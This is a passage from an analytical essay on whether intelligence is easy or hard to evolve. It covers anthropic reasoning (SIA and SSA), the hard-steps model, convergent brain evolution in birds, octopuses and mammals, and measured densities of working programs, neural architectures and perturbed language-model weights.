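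The obvious objection to SIA is that it settles a biological question with almost no biological evidence. Bostrom illustrates this with the example of a "presumptuous philosopher", which Neal describes. Two theories of the universe fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA considers the first theory a trillion times as likely. If experiments later seem to refute it, he'll conclude that the experimenters made a mistake, since mistakes are much more common than one in a trillion. Worse, SIA requires anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us to become certain that it is real. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reject one attempt to defend SIA against such objections.

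Neal thinks the philosopher is less presumptuous when the theories disagree about how densely observers are spread through a universe of a given size. Easy and hard evolution disagree in this way, since they differ in the share of planets where intelligence evolves. He imagines that a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, and that their existence doesn't depend on planets. Those in our Sun look at the Earth and find people on it. They would have expected this if evolution were easy, but the odds against it would have been 10^1000 to one if evolution were hard. So they conclude, by ordinary reasoning, that evolution is easy. Once we have talked to them, we have the same evidence they do, and it would be strange for us to disagree.

 

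The example is persuasive, but it does not quite refute SSA because, as Neal concedes, believers in SSA can restore agreement by putting humans and star-beings in one reference class. Both groups then end up at even odds if the star-beings are few, but become confident that evolution is easy if star-beings vastly outnumber everyone who lives on planets. The number of star-beings looks irrelevant to how hard it is to evolve a brain, so this result counts against SSA.

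*How to Select Observers* (2020) argues instead that SIA gives wrong answers in some kinds of selection, including cases in which the theories being compared exclude each other. Easy and hard evolution exclude each other, so on that view SIA should not be used to compare them.

### Objections to SSA

Animals are a real counterpart to the star-beings. Suppose that creatures about as clever as crows live on most planets with life, and that only the step from them to us may be hard. If the reference class contains only beings with human-level intelligence, SSA leaves easy and hard evolution at even odds. If it contains every conscious animal, a random member is about 10^1000 times less likely to have human-level intelligence when evolution is hard, so given that we have it, SSA favours easy evolution almost as strongly as SIA does. The gap between the two rules can therefore depend on whether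 crows belong in the class, which biology doesn't settle.

Neal objects that the choice of reference class has no connection to beliefs about the world and so should not affect them. He objects to the doomsday argument, which also relies on SSA, for the same reason. That argument starts from the fact that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. Under SSA, you are more likely to be in that position if there will only ever be a few hundred billion humans than if there will be hundreds of trillions, so you should expect humanity to die out sooner than you had thought. SIA cancels this effect, as it did in the coin toss. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that every rival to SIA has to accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

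Azhar and colleagues try to avoid an arbitrary choice by making the class as narrow as possible, including only observers who share all of one's present beliefs about oneself and one's surroundings. They then weight each possible universe by the number of such observers in it, which amounts to SIA. They set aside the problem of how to count observers in an infinite universe.

### Doing without a special rule

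Neal drops both assumptions. He conditions on everything you remember, treating it as the fact that someone with exactly those memories exists, and then applies ordinary probability theory. This method needs no reference class and avoids some odd results. For example, Earth has about 10^21 times as many bacteria as humans, so a naive use of SIA would multiply the odds that bacteria are intelligent by 10^21. Under Neal's method, the odds don't change, because intelligent bacteria would not make it more likely that a person with your memories exists.

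However, his method gives nearly the same answer as SIA on whether evolution is easy or hard, because a person with your memories is far more likely to exist if evolution tends to produce people. Neal applies the method only to universes small enough that they probably don't contain two people with identical memories, though such a universe can still be extremely large. In a universe so large that someone with your memories would almost certainly exist under either hypothesis, that person's existence would no longer be evidence for one over the other. Ordinary conditioning therefore doesn't avoid the dispute entirely, because its result depends on the size of the universe.

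Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, doubts that there is a right answer. She argues that reason never compels us to assign particular probabilities to purely self-locating questions, which ask who or where one is among the observers in a world. From a practical point of view, she thinks, such probabilities encode our goals. The coin toss may illustrate her point. If everyone guesses tails before learning their room number, the average number of correct guesses is 500; if everyone guesses heads, it is 5. But each policy has the same 50 per cent chance of being right about the coin. Someone who wants as many people as possible to be right therefore has a reason to follow SIA, while someone who cares only about whether the group is right does not.

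A reader who can't decide between the rules might average the probabilities they give. If she gives SIA a 30 per cent chance of being correct, and would otherwise think easy and hard evolution equally likely, her probability for easy evolution is about 65 per cent. The shift from 50 to 65 per cent is modest given that SIA multiplies the odds by 10^1000, and its size depends almost entirely on how likely she thinks SIA is to be correct, which is a philosophical question.

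### When the first success prevents a second

The pessimists' count of lineages also needs correcting. Planets without a success have no one to count lineages, so we should consider only planets with at least one. In the earlier example of 100 lineages, a single success is then still evidence against large chances per lineage, but not against very small ones, even though very small chances would leave most planets with no success at all.

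| Chance per lineage | Exactly one success, among all planets | Exactly one, among planets with at least one | Exactly one, if the first success prevents others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 100% |
| 1% | 37% | 58% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 99.995% | 100% |

The third column shows that one success is no evidence against a very small chance once we leave out the planets without observers. The last column shows that it is no evidence against a large chance either, if the first species to succeed stops the rest. Every planet with observers then has exactly one origin, whatever the chance, so we can't use the count to estimate it.

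Shulman and Bostrom think such pre-emption is plausible. Humans have caused mass extinctions, including those of all other hominids, and are firmly established as the dominant tool-users. Pre-emption would also be quick by evolutionary standards. Even if the step were so easy that a new species capable of technology arose every 10 million years on average, and the first took 100,000 years to shut out the others, the chance of a second arising in time would be only about 1 per cent.

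The argument works less well for intelligence without technology. A species of intelligent sea creatures that could not make tools would not prevent another intelligent species from evolving, so humans might share the planet with it. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that most known intelligent animals can handle tools, with whales and dolphins as possible exceptions.

It is also unclear exactly what evolved only once. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) notes that crows and several other animals use tools, and that wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes follow another animal's gaze. Humans have some of these abilities to a higher degree, so it is uncertain whether human intelligence required a separate hard step. The paper also raises the possibility that humans kept at least one closely related species with human-like intelligence from surviving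 alongside them.

Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, argues that evolution does not tend towards human-like intelligence. He calls the opposing view the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the film in which other apes take over once a nuclear war has destroyed human civilisation. On that view, another species would evolve to fill the role of the intelligent animal if humans did not already fill it. This explains why none has done so while humans are around, but not why none did so in the hundreds of millions of years before humans existed.

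Even that long absence is partly a selection effect, because the first technological species on any planet finds no predecessors, however easily such a species evolves. If dinosaurs had built telescopes 100 million years ago and kept later species from doing the same, they would have been asking why no earlier species had done it. But the time a planet takes to produce its first technological species can still vary, and so can what other animals have achieved by then.

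## What other animals and the timing of evolution show

People could have evolved on a planet where no other animal was clever, just as they could have evolved on one where no animal had sonar. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look at clever animals whose ancestors split from ours long ago. These animals' abilities are probably fairly easy to evolve, at least from the last ancestor they share with us.

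Evidence from other animals matters most to people who accept SSA, since SIA favours easy evolution even without it. Suppose clever animals appear independently on other branches 0.01 times per planet on average. The chance of three or more cases on one planet is then about 1 in 6 million. If the average is three, the chance is about 58 per cent. Earth seems to have at least three cases, but how strongly they support easy evolution depends on how independent they are and how much their intelligence resembles ours.

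### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last ancestor we share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. They remember, use tools and communicate by visual signals. People have also caught them unscrewing jar lids and escaping from aquarium tanks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025).

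Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects, and they deceive other birds to protect their hidden food.

Elephants split from our branch only about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that rates them as comparable to the non-human great apes, based on their tool use, number sense, empathy and ability to recognise themselves in a mirror.

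The older the ancestor we share with an animal, the more of the evolution of intelligence that animal can help us test. Our common ancestor with elephants already had a mammal's brain, so elephants can show only that the last 100 million years of that evolution were fairly easy. Our common ancestor with octopuses had almost no brain, but octopus brains are so unlike ours that it is harder to tell whether octopuses evolved the same kind of intelligence. Our common ancestor with crows lived between these two, and biologists have studied the relation between bird and mammal brains in the most detail.

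### How birds and mammals build their brains

In mammals, much of reasoning and perception takes place in the neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. Birds have nothing that looks like it. Their neurons form clusters without obvious layers, and a century ago anatomists concluded that birds acted mostly on reflex.

In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the connections in one of these clusters, the dorsal ventricular ridge, and found circuits like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. If he was right, crows are weaker evidence, because crows and humans started with the same circuits. A few decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates have. He concluded that the two structures had evolved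 separately.

Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 bear on this dispute. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three animals process sensory information through three kinds of neuron in sequence. The first kind receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, the second combines them, and the third sends the result to other regions. To find out when each kind of neuron formed, the team injected embryos at different stages with a chemical that newly formed cells take up.

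The order in which neurons form differed between species. In the chick's ridge, the neurons that receive signals form first, while in the mouse's neocortex other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse combine signals, but the last to form in the comparable part of the chick's ridge are not part of the relay. Both orders occur in geckos, in different parts of the brain. Chicks and mice also had quite different patterns of gene activity in their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, but much the same patterns in their inhibitory neurons, which dampen signals. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits had evolved separately and converged on a similar function.

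In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. Birds and bats inherited forelimbs from a common ancestor, and their forelimbs then evolved into wings independently. Birds and mammals likewise inherited a pallium and many of its inhibitory cells, and seem to have evolved their circuits from them independently.

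The conclusion assumes that an inherited circuit keeps its inherited way of developing. As evidence, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues cite the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, which develops in the same order in several of these animals. But they acknowledge that some researchers count cells with matching gene activity as inherited, no matter where in the embryo those cells come from.

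Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that neurons in two distant regions of the bird brain become similar late in development although they come from different parts of the embryo. This supports the case for separate origins, which requires that adult cells can converge. But it also supports the other side, because it weakens any argument that infers what a neuron is from where it forms. Henrik Kaessmann, a member of the team, makes this second point in AlphaGalileo's *Complex Evolution*.

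The third study found more shared inheritance. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. One group of excitatory neurons in birds most resembled the neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex, a resemblance that Zaremba and colleagues also report.

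Experts still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the results fitted Karten's ideas better. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the first study, said both were right.

On balance, the studies support independent origins for the circuits, though not for all of their parts. They are less direct evidence about intelligence, because the birds were chickens, the circuits handle sensory information, and none of the studies compared how crows and chimpanzees plan ahead. Geckos also have a version of the circuit, so having one is not enough to make an animal clever.

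If two lineages build a circuit in different ways and end up with much the same arrangement, evolution can evidently reach that arrangement by more than one path. This bears on navigability, but it gives no sign that solutions are dense, meaning that many different arrangements would work. Tosches thinks vertebrates have few ways to make an intelligent brain. Octopuses are better evidence of variety, since their brains look nothing like ours apart from being made of neurons.

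### Luck that the animals may share with us

Clever animals may have brains that cannot be improved much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare such brains to chess programs, whose skill did not carry over to other tasks. Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do pretty much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. A 400-gram version of the bird's brain might far outperform the chimpanzee's, or the design might work well only when it is small. No bird has a brain that large, so the comparison cannot show which is true.

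The animals also share whatever luck came before their branches separated. Some of that luck, such as a favourable climate or the absence of large meteor impacts, would matter little to engineers. Their common ancestor's neurons might matter more. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, although some biologists now suspect that comb jellies, simple marine animals, evolved theirs separately. If neurons were very hard to evolve, something about them may also be hard to design, and computer models of neurons may have missed it.

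An early adaptation can make later ones look easy to evolve. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and some of the same genes control their growth. The common ancestor already had both the opsins and the genes. The repeated evolution of eyes shows that they evolve easily in animals with opsins, but we can't infer from it how hard it was for opsins to evolve. Some equally obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor may have made later intelligence possible.

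The ancestor's nervous system may also have been unusually good. Suppose that nervous systems arise quickly on every planet with animals, that only one kind in a thousand can develop into a human-level brain, and that whichever kind comes first fills every niche and keeps out the rest. Human-level brains then can't evolve on 999 planets out of a thousand. All the observers live on the remaining planet, where the octopuses, crows and elephants have the good kind of nervous system too. They would see several clever animals and an ordinary-looking history, even though their planet was a rare exception.

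The animal evidence can't rule this out, and neither can the timing, because a lucky event takes no longer than an unlucky one. Engineers could hit similar dead ends, but they can dissect the nervous systems that worked.

### Did the dinosaurs hold brains back?

A related objection is that animals on separate branches may have shared a lucky event long after they diverged. Older charts of brain size, adjusted for body size, seem to show no increase among land animals throughout the age of the dinosaurs, then an increase as soon as an asteroid ended it 66 million years ago. If dinosaurs had kept other animals from becoming more intelligent, our ancestors needed an impact large enough to kill the dinosaurs but small enough for our ancestors to survive. Crows and elephants would have benefited from the same impact, so they would be poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

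More recent work on fossil skulls contradicts both halves of that history. For *Fossil Evidence on Origin of the Mammalian Brain*, Rowe, Macrini and Luo (2011) scanned two close relatives of the first mammals from the early Jurassic, more than 100 million years before the impact. They found that brains had already grown in two bursts, probably driven largely by a better sense of smell. Some small dinosaurs closely related to birds also had large brains for their size.

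Bertrand and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, found that after the impact, mammals' brains at first became smaller relative to their bodies, because their bodies grew faster. Starting about ten million years later, several groups independently evolved much larger brains. The team suggests that this happened as habitats filled up and competition increased.

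A weaker version of the objection still holds, because the largest brains on land all appeared after the extinction and nobody can tell whether they would have appeared without it. But the independent increases in several groups suggest that evolution could readily enlarge the brains of many mammals once conditions were right. If large brains did depend on a lucky asteroid impact, that would then suggest that suitable environments are rare, as in Ngo's hard paths hypothesis, but would reveal little about how rare good brain designs are. The objection also applies less to octopuses, which live in the sea and whose soft brains leave almost no fossils.

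### The hard-steps model

Timing offers separate evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared after a large part of the Earth's habitable period had passed. He asked how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if planets stayed habitable forever. This time has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so it could be far shorter than the habitable period, far longer or, by coincidence, about the same.

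If the average time for intelligence to evolve were far shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet. For example, with an average of 100 million years and a constant chance per year, a wait of at least 4 billion years would happen only about 4 times in 10^18. Carter also thought a coincidence unlikely, so he concluded that the average is far longer. Intelligence would then fail to evolve in time on nearly all planets like ours, and we would be on one of the exceptions.

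How convincing this is depends on which average times seemed possible beforehand. Suppose we spread probability evenly over the orders of magnitude from a million years to 10^26 years, then rule out everything below a billion. Sixteen of the 17 remaining orders of magnitude lie above 10 billion years, so hard evolution looks very likely. If the range had stopped at 10^12 years, only two of the three remaining orders of magnitude would lie above 10 billion.

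Carter proposed that the long average came from one or more hard steps, each with an expected waiting time longer than the habitable period. Hanson explains why we can't recognise these steps in the record by how long they took. He imagines people who each have one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the people who open all five in time.

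In Hanson's example, the five locks took about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours in a successful attempt. The two easy locks took noticeably less time, but the other three took nearly the same time, although one is a hundred times as hard as another. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take an average of 0.2 to 0.3 hours in the successful attempts. So among hard steps, the time a step took is weak evidence of how hard it was. Hannun takes the long wait for multicellular life as a sign that simulated evolution might struggle to produce it. It might, but a much harder step could have taken just as long on a planet where observers evolved.

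The total time is more informative. Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order, and that each has a small constant chance per year once the one before it is complete. If r₁, r₂ and so on are those chances, the probability of finishing all n steps by time t is roughly

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ × tⁿ / n!.

We can only observe planets that finished within the habitable period, T. To take account of this, we divide by the same expression with T in place of t. The unknown chances cancel, which leaves

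P(finished by t, given finished by T) = (t/T)ⁿ.

Shulman and Bostrom use a habitable period of about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Humans therefore evolved after 80 per cent of the period had passed. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing them all that early is 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent.

| Hard steps (n) | Chance of finishing with at least 1.1 billion years left | Average time left |
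|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
| 2 | 64% | 1.8 billion years |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 billion years |
| 7 | 21% | 690 million years |
| 10 | 11% | 500 million years |
| 20 | 1% | 260 million years |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 54 million years |

Shulman concludes that there were probably between zero and seven hard steps. The upper limit is uncertain because we don't know exactly when Earth will stop being habitable. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* puts this at 1 billion years from now, give or take 500 million. With seven steps, the chance of finishing as early as we did is 47 per cent if half a billion years remain, and 13 per cent if 1.5 billion do. But hundreds of hard steps are implausible on any of these figures, so evolution must have progressed at roughly its ordinary pace between a few lucky events.

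The model also limits how many hard steps are likely to have happened recently. If the last one produced human intelligence, the others should be scattered at random over the 4.4 billion years before it. With seven steps in all, the chance that another fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is less than 1 per cent. The chance that another fell since the first primates, 55 to 85 million years ago, is about 7 to 11 per cent. Over the roughly 600 million years since early nervous systems, it is about 58 per cent, so timing alone does not rule out a second hard step between worms and apes.

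None of this limits how hard a single step can be, because the formula does not depend on each step's odds. A step with odds of 1 in 10^1000 would leave the same record as one with odds of 1 in 100.

The formula also assumes that steps are permanent. If asteroids sometimes wiped out the organisms that had taken a step, successful planets would tend to be those where the later steps happened quickly, before the next disaster. The model would then underestimate the number of hard steps, although Shulman and Bostrom expect plausible rates of disaster to make only a modest difference.

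### Whether the steps were hard at all

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, which Daniel Mills and three colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2025, proposes that there were no hard steps. It starts with the five candidates that earlier writers suggested most often: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once. They are also fairly evenly spaced, on average 840 million years apart, and the longest gap is only two to three times the shortest.

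Mills and his colleagues accept that the even spacing fits the hard-steps model. This fit supports the model less than it seems to, because the model predicts gaps that are equal only on average, and the gaps on any one planet should vary a lot. Four gaps set by chance alone would all be within a factor of three of each other only about one time in ten. People also chose the five candidate steps after the fact, some of them with the model's predictions in mind.

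The paper's main argument is that an event can be unique without having been unlikely. For example, it may have happened several times, but the evidence of the other cases disappeared. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a free-living bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic part, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably not recognise what they had done.

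The first lineage to succeed may also stop others from succeeding, as humans may have done to rival tool-users. An early organism that made oxygen could have outcompeted newcomers before their chemistry worked well. Or success can destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and later organisms added oxygen to the air, so life could not easily begin that way again.

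Carter's question of why humans took so long remains. Mills and his colleagues suggest that complex cells, animals and humans each needed particular conditions on Earth, which took geological ages to develop. Humans could then have appeared fairly soon after it became possible, without any improbable step. Such delays also reduce the number of hard steps consistent with the timing. If 2 of the 4.4 billion years were spent waiting for oxygen, the time available for hard steps shrinks from 5.5 to 3.5 billion years, and the chance of finishing seven of them this early falls from 21 to about 7 per cent.

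But waiting for the right conditions does not rule out luck. Living things produced the oxygen, so the wait could be short only if photosynthesis evolved soon enough. And if most planets took 20 billion years to become suitable for large animals, no observers would be there to notice. Centauri Dreams, a website about space exploration, objects that the origin of life is still an obvious hard step. Life began here, but we can't draw firm conclusions from that until someone finds a second, independent origin, perhaps on Mars or inside an icy moon.

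Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* fairly describes the paper as a qualitative review, since the paper gives no probabilities for the steps. The researchers say they have not refuted the hard-steps model and claim only to offer a testable alternative. They have removed a reason to think the candidate steps were hard, but have not shown that any of them was easy.

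### Contingency and convergence

Biologists had argued about much the same question without the mathematics. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of fossils about 508 million years old. Many of its animals seemed to belong to no living group. Gould thought nobody could have predicted which of them would have descendants, and that if the history of life ran again from the same point, it would almost certainly produce nothing like humans.

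Simon Conway Morris studied the same fossils and came to nearly the opposite view. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected many cases of convergent evolution, from eyes to social behaviour, and argued that evolution keeps arriving at a limited number of good solutions. He thought that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable on a planet like ours once life had begun, although life itself might be extremely rare.

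Gould and Conway Morris disagree less than it seems, because Gould was mostly talking about particular lineages and Conway Morris about abilities. If evolution ran again, it might produce no primates but still produce an animal that builds telescopes. Later research also found that many of the strange Burgess Shale animals were early relatives of living groups. This weakens Gould's example, though it does not show that their survival was predictable.

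Conway Morris lists traits that evolved repeatedly, but to estimate how often evolution converges on a trait, we would also have to count the lineages that had a similar opportunity and did not evolve it. Human-level intelligence, the case that matters most here, is not on his list. He explains some such absences by what he calls incumbency, meaning that organisms that already hold a niche are very hard to dislodge. That could be true, but it lets him count traits that evolved many times as evidence for his view without counting traits that evolved only once as evidence against it.

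A laboratory version of Gould's thought experiment gives some support to both. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's group has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from the same ancestor. All twelve came to grow faster, in broadly similar ways. But Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported that after about 31,500 generations only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in its surroundings, when oxygen was present. When they restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. An earlier mutation had apparently made the ability easier to evolve. If researchers had started twelve new populations from one of those later samples, several might have evolved the ability, making it look easier to evolve than it was. Octopuses, crows and elephants may make intelligence look easier to evolve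 than it was in the same way, because they all descend from the same wormlike ancestor.

### Which parts of the path look easy

The evidence that evolution can readily produce intelligence is strongest for the range from simple nervous systems to animals about as clever as crows. Octopuses evolved through nearly all of this range separately from us, and birds and several groups of mammals did so through later parts of it. Starting from the kind of nervous system our wormlike ancestor had, evolution seems able to produce learning, memory and tool use fairly easily.

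We can learn almost nothing from other animals about evolution before our common ancestor, because they share that history with us. The timing of evolution is consistent with several hard steps in that period. Most would matter little to engineers, who don't need to invent cells or wait for oxygen. But if evolution found a suitable kind of neuron or nervous system by luck, general intelligence could be harder to design than it appears.

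We can also learn very little from the evolutionary record about the last stretch, from the abilities of crows and chimpanzees to those of humans. Only one lineage has completed it, possibly because the first to do so pre-empted others. The timing suggests that this stretch contained at most one hard step, but puts no limit on how hard that step was.

How far this should change someone's mind depends on where they expected the difficulty to lie. Suppose they give a 50 per cent chance that a single barrier makes intelligence extremely hard to evolve, and think the barrier is equally likely to lie before neurons evolved, in the evolution of neurons, between worms and crows, or between crows and humans. Ruling out a barrier between worms and crows lowers that chance only to about 43 per cent. If they had put the whole 50 per cent between worms and crows, perhaps because they thought learning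 and tool use were the main obstacle, it would fall to almost nothing.

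## How common working programs, architectures and weights are where this has been measured

Researchers can draw programs and neural networks at random, test each one and count the successes. They can't do the same for early nervous systems, because counting how many could have led to intelligence would require rerunning the history of life. The success rates for programs and networks range from about one in a trillion to more than one in two, depending on what researchers drew and what they counted as a success.

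### Small programs

In *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, Mike Stimpson made some of the most direct measurements of how common working programs are. His programs had to sort shuffled lists of 10, 30 and 50 numbers, and he wrote them in three simple languages that differ in how much a single statement does. In the easiest, one statement sets up a loop and another compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, so three statements are enough to sort a list. The middle language keeps the compare-and-swap statement but has no ready-made loop, and the hardest has neither. Stimpson needed 11 statements to sort a list in the middle language and 12 in the hardest. He generated random programs until at least 1,000 of them worked in the easiest language, and aimed for 100 in each of the others.

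He also let populations of 20 programs evolve until one of them worked. Multiplying the number of generations by 20 gives the number of programs tested, which we can compare with the number blind sampling would need at the same density.

| Language | Variables | Density of working programs | Programs tested by evolution (median) | Programs needed by blind sampling (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
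| Easiest | 2 | 1 in 760 | 4,800 | 530 |
| Easiest | 20 | 1 in 470,000 | 210,000 | 330,000 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 in 390,000 | 600,000 | 270,000 |
| Hardest | 2 | 1 in 31 million | 700,000 | 21 million |

When working programs were fairly common, evolution was about nine times slower than guessing, presumably because a small population keeps producing variations on the same few failures. A larger population reduces this disadvantage. With five variables in the easiest language, a population of 20 had to test about 15,000 programs and a population of 160 about 4,000, while guessing would take about 3,600. In the hardest language, evolution needed only about a thirtieth as many programs as guessing.

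Stimpson's rule that the number of generations grows as one over the square root of the density is only approximate. As he went from 2 to 20 variables in the easiest language, the density fell about 620-fold. The rule predicts a 25-fold increase in generations, but they increased 44-fold. He found a similar relationship in a second system, in which tree-shaped programs had to work out whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. About half of all possible programs in that system had the maximum length of 200 elements, but evolution mostly produced programs with fewer than 100, so he measured the density among programs of roughly the lengths that evolution favoured.

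The rule fails when something other than the number of variables changes. In the easiest language with two variables, lengthening the programs from 6 to 20 statements more than doubled the density of working programs, yet evolution took about 370 generations instead of 240. Working programs were also 80 times rarer in the hardest language than in the middle one, but evolution took only 16 per cent more generations to find one. Stimpson tentatively suggests that evolution in the middle language favours the wrong changes, because adding a compare-and-swap statement usually improves the score a little, even if it overwrites part of a nearly finished loop.

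In AutoML-Zero, Real and colleagues searched a far sparser space of programs, where as few as one in 10^12 was good even for a trivial task. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions and one that updated the memory after each example. When the task was to tell two kinds of small image apart, evolution eventually produced two-layer neural networks that learned by gradient descent, which random search would have had almost no chance of finding.

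### Architectures

Architecture search gave very different results in 2019, when researchers building a benchmark called NAS-Bench-101 trained all of the roughly 423,000 architectures in a small space to sort pictures into ten classes. Each architecture repeats a module of up to seven nodes, and every node except the input and output performs one of three standard operations. More than half of the architectures classified over 90 per cent of new pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent. The best reached about 94.3 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent for a module modelled on a well-known human design. Solutions in this space are therefore dense at a standard of 90 per cent but become much rarer when it is raised to 94.

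In the same year, Li and Talwalkar's *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* compared random search with more elaborate methods on one image task and one text task. Random search that abandoned unpromising candidates early did at least as well as ENAS, then a leading method. Random search did better still when all the candidates shared one set of weights, so that testing each one took much less computation. One would expect this in a dense space, where more elaborate methods can improve little on random search.

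Unlike AutoML-Zero's search space, these spaces came with a tested training method and components that people already knew to be good. The 2019 results therefore suggest only that once people have found good components and a way to train them, many arrangements of those components work.

More recent evidence comes from changing architectures that already work. Researchers often run ablations, in which they remove or alter one component of a system and measure the effect. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) compares 935 ablations from 161 papers with the effects of mutations in viruses, yeast, flies and other organisms. Of the 568 ablations that removed a component outright, 68 per cent made the system worse, 19 per cent made little difference and 13 per cent improved it. In the organisms, only 1 to 6 per cent of mutations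 were beneficial.

Spiro finds that the two distributions have similar shapes, with a long tail of very harmful changes. He concludes that the structure of the design space determines the statistics of evolution, whether the changes come from mutation or from engineers. In his view, the higher share of changes that are improvements in AI measures how much engineers' foresight helps.

But ablations are a poor substitute for mutations. Researchers usually remove a component to show that it helps, so they expect the score to fall. If it rises, the result surprises them, so it is hardly evidence that they foresaw the improvement. The papers also describe finished systems, from which researchers had probably already dropped many components that didn't help.

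The way Spiro gathered the data is also a problem. He collected 140 of the ablations by hand and used a language model to extract the other 795. None of the 140 improved the system, compared with 15.3 per cent of the 795. He attributes the difference to the hand-collected set containing only removals, but the two sets also differ when only removals are counted. The 13 per cent figure implies that about 74 of the 568 removals were improvements. None of those came from the hand-collected set, so about 17 per cent of the 428 removals that the language model extracted must have been improvements. If the hand-collected removals had the same rate, the chance of finding no improvements in 140 would be a few in a trillion.

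The landmark papers that Spiro read himself may differ from ordinary ones, but extraction errors could also explain the gap. His formula subtracts the original score from the new one, and his methods section doesn't mention reversing the sign for measures such as error rates, where higher is worse. If some entries have the wrong sign, he has counted harmful changes as improvements.

The biological side of the comparison is weak as well. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two organisms. He generated artificial data from published summaries for the others, including fruit flies and yeast, which gave the closest matches in shape. Before comparing shapes, he rescaled the distributions to the same average and spread, which hides differences in how harmful the changes typically are. He also says that one measure of shape for AI falls within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6,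 but its value is 0.65.

So Spiro's conclusion doesn't follow from his data. He acknowledges that deliberate damage to ordinary software produces a similar distribution, so the shape could just reflect that these systems have many parts. He thinks evolution is a better explanation because two other patterns also match, bursts of new architectures and the repeated invention of features such as attention. But machine-learning researchers read one another's papers, and he accepts that his counts of independent inventions are upper limits. His most useful finding about density is that, in the extracted data, about a third of removals left the system no worse. If those data are roughly right, working architectures have many working neighbours, at least among the designs that people chose to publish.

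### Weights near a pretrained model

The highest densities measured so far are for the weights of large language models. Gan and Isola took models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights and made 500 copies of each, changing all the weights slightly and at random in every copy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, none of the smallest model's copies did as well as the original, while 64 per cent of the largest model's copies did at least as well. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8 per cent for the smallest model to 60 per cent for the largest.

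If a random change only reshuffled which borderline questions a model got right, about half of the copies would match or beat the original by chance. Part of the rise could therefore mean only that large models tolerate random changes better. But the share of copies that gained at least 5 per cent also rose with model size, which tolerance alone doesn't easily explain.

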